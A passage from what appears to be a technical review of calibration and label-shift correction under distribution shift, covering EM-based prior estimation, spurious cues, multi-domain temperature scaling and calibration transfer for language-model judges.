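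In the bird example, the share of waterbirds stays the same, so label shift alone does not describe the change. Sun, Ebrahimi and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond Invariance*, handle this change by treating each combination of label and cue as a separate class. They train a classifier to predict the combinations, calibrate it, estimate each combination's new share by EM, adjust the probabilities to match, and add them up for each label. Their method assumes that the distribution of inputs within each combination stays the same, and it needs training data in which the cue is labeled.

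The experiments used Colored MNIST and chest X-rays, where the label was fluid around the lung and the cue was the patient's sex. The ranking performance of ordinary classifiers fell steadily as the cue's correlation with the label moved away from its training value. Classifiers designed to ignore the cue maintained about the same performance throughout. The adapted classifiers matched them when the cue carried no information and did better otherwise, because they could use the cue whether its new correlation with the label was positive or negative.

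On Waterbirds, where conflicting images are much more common in the test set, adaptation raised average accuracy from 93.2% to 95.2%. On Civil Comments, average accuracy was 85.0% with adaptation and 88.0% with ordinary training. Sun and colleagues measured accuracy and ranking, so their results do not show whether the adapted probabilities were calibrated.

In *Label Shift Estimation With Incremental Prior Update*, Zhang, Batista and Kanhere (2026) explain that EM converges to the true class shares only if the classifier gives the right probability for every class, which average calibration does not ensure. Their own method requires less strict calibration. It counts the predicted labels of the most confident cases, then goes through the remaining cases from most to least confident, using the running count to adjust each prediction before adding its label to the count. It estimated label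 frequencies more accurately than EM on MNIST and CIFAR-10.

But the method assumes that the most confident predictions are nearly all correct, which may be false when a classifier relies on a spurious cue.

The estimates can also miss a change that the model cannot represent. In *Label-Space Mismatch Distorts Cross-Cohort Evaluation in Breast Cancer Molecular Subtyping* (2026), the annotation standard for the new patients did not include one of the tumour classes. The tested methods for estimating proportions and detecting shifts did not reveal the omission, and the paper concludes that the correction has to come from the data's documentation.

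### Temperature scaling fitted on several environments

Yu and colleagues' multi-domain temperature scaling predicts a temperature from the network's internal features and needs no labels or estimated proportions from the new population. They also tested it on environments they had not used for fitting. For a ResNet-50, the table gives the average ECE within these new environments, with the average absolute difference between confidence and accuracy in brackets, both in per cent.

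| Images | Uncorrected | One temperature | Predicted temperature |
|---|---|---|---|
| ImageNet with artificial corruptions | 6.9 (5.2) | 5.7 (4.0) | 4.6 (1.7) |
| Cells | 26.2 (26.2) | 13.8 (13.7) | 5.3 (4.8) |
| Landmarks | 11.4 (9.7) | 10.8 (9.4) | 9.8 (8.1) |

The gains were large for cells and small for landmarks. Some landmark environments may have had as few as 300 photographs. With 20 bins, even a perfectly calibrated classifier could have an ECE of up to about 8% on a sample that small. The difference between confidence and accuracy has much less of this small-sample bias, but it also improved only slightly.

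Yu and colleagues prove that the error in a new environment is small if the correction works in every environment used for fitting and the new environment resembles a mixture of them. Their ImageNet test suits this condition, because they fitted on clean images and on the mildest and most severe corruptions, then tested on the levels in between. The bird example does not suit it, because mixing a collection with 5% conflicting images and one with 20% cannot give 50%. The network's features would also have to distinguish the two collections, which differ only in how many images conflict.

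### A few labels from the new population

When a new population provides no labels, we have to make some assumption about it. Suppose two populations contain identical inputs, but the outcome occurs 25% of the time in one and 75% in the other. Any constant prediction differs from the true rate by at least 0.25 in at least one of them. Afrin and Shihab prove more generally that every procedure that uses only old labels and new unlabelled cases has a calibration error of at least 0.25 in some possible population.

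They also tested how well corrections transfer in practice. Thirteen language models scored answers for correctness on eight tasks, including mathematics, summarisation and programming, and the researchers applied corrections fitted on one task to another. Platt scaling fitted on the old task did harm in 34% of transfers, compared with 9% for a temperature fitted to only 16 labelled answers from the new task.

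The difference in accuracy between two tasks was a poor predictor of transfer failure. The correlation was 0.25 (95% interval −0.09 to 0.55), and it fell to 0.09 when another model wrote the answers. A test based on this difference, designed to reject a correction only when its error must exceed a set limit, had a power of only 0.13 with 1,024 labels.

Each task had only 40 answers, 24 of them for testing, and most of the judges were small models, so the exact rates are uncertain. Sixteen labels also give only a rough correction. At an accuracy of 0.66, the margin of error is ±0.23, nearly as large as the 0.27 gap in the bird example. Only about eight of the 16 images would be conflicting.
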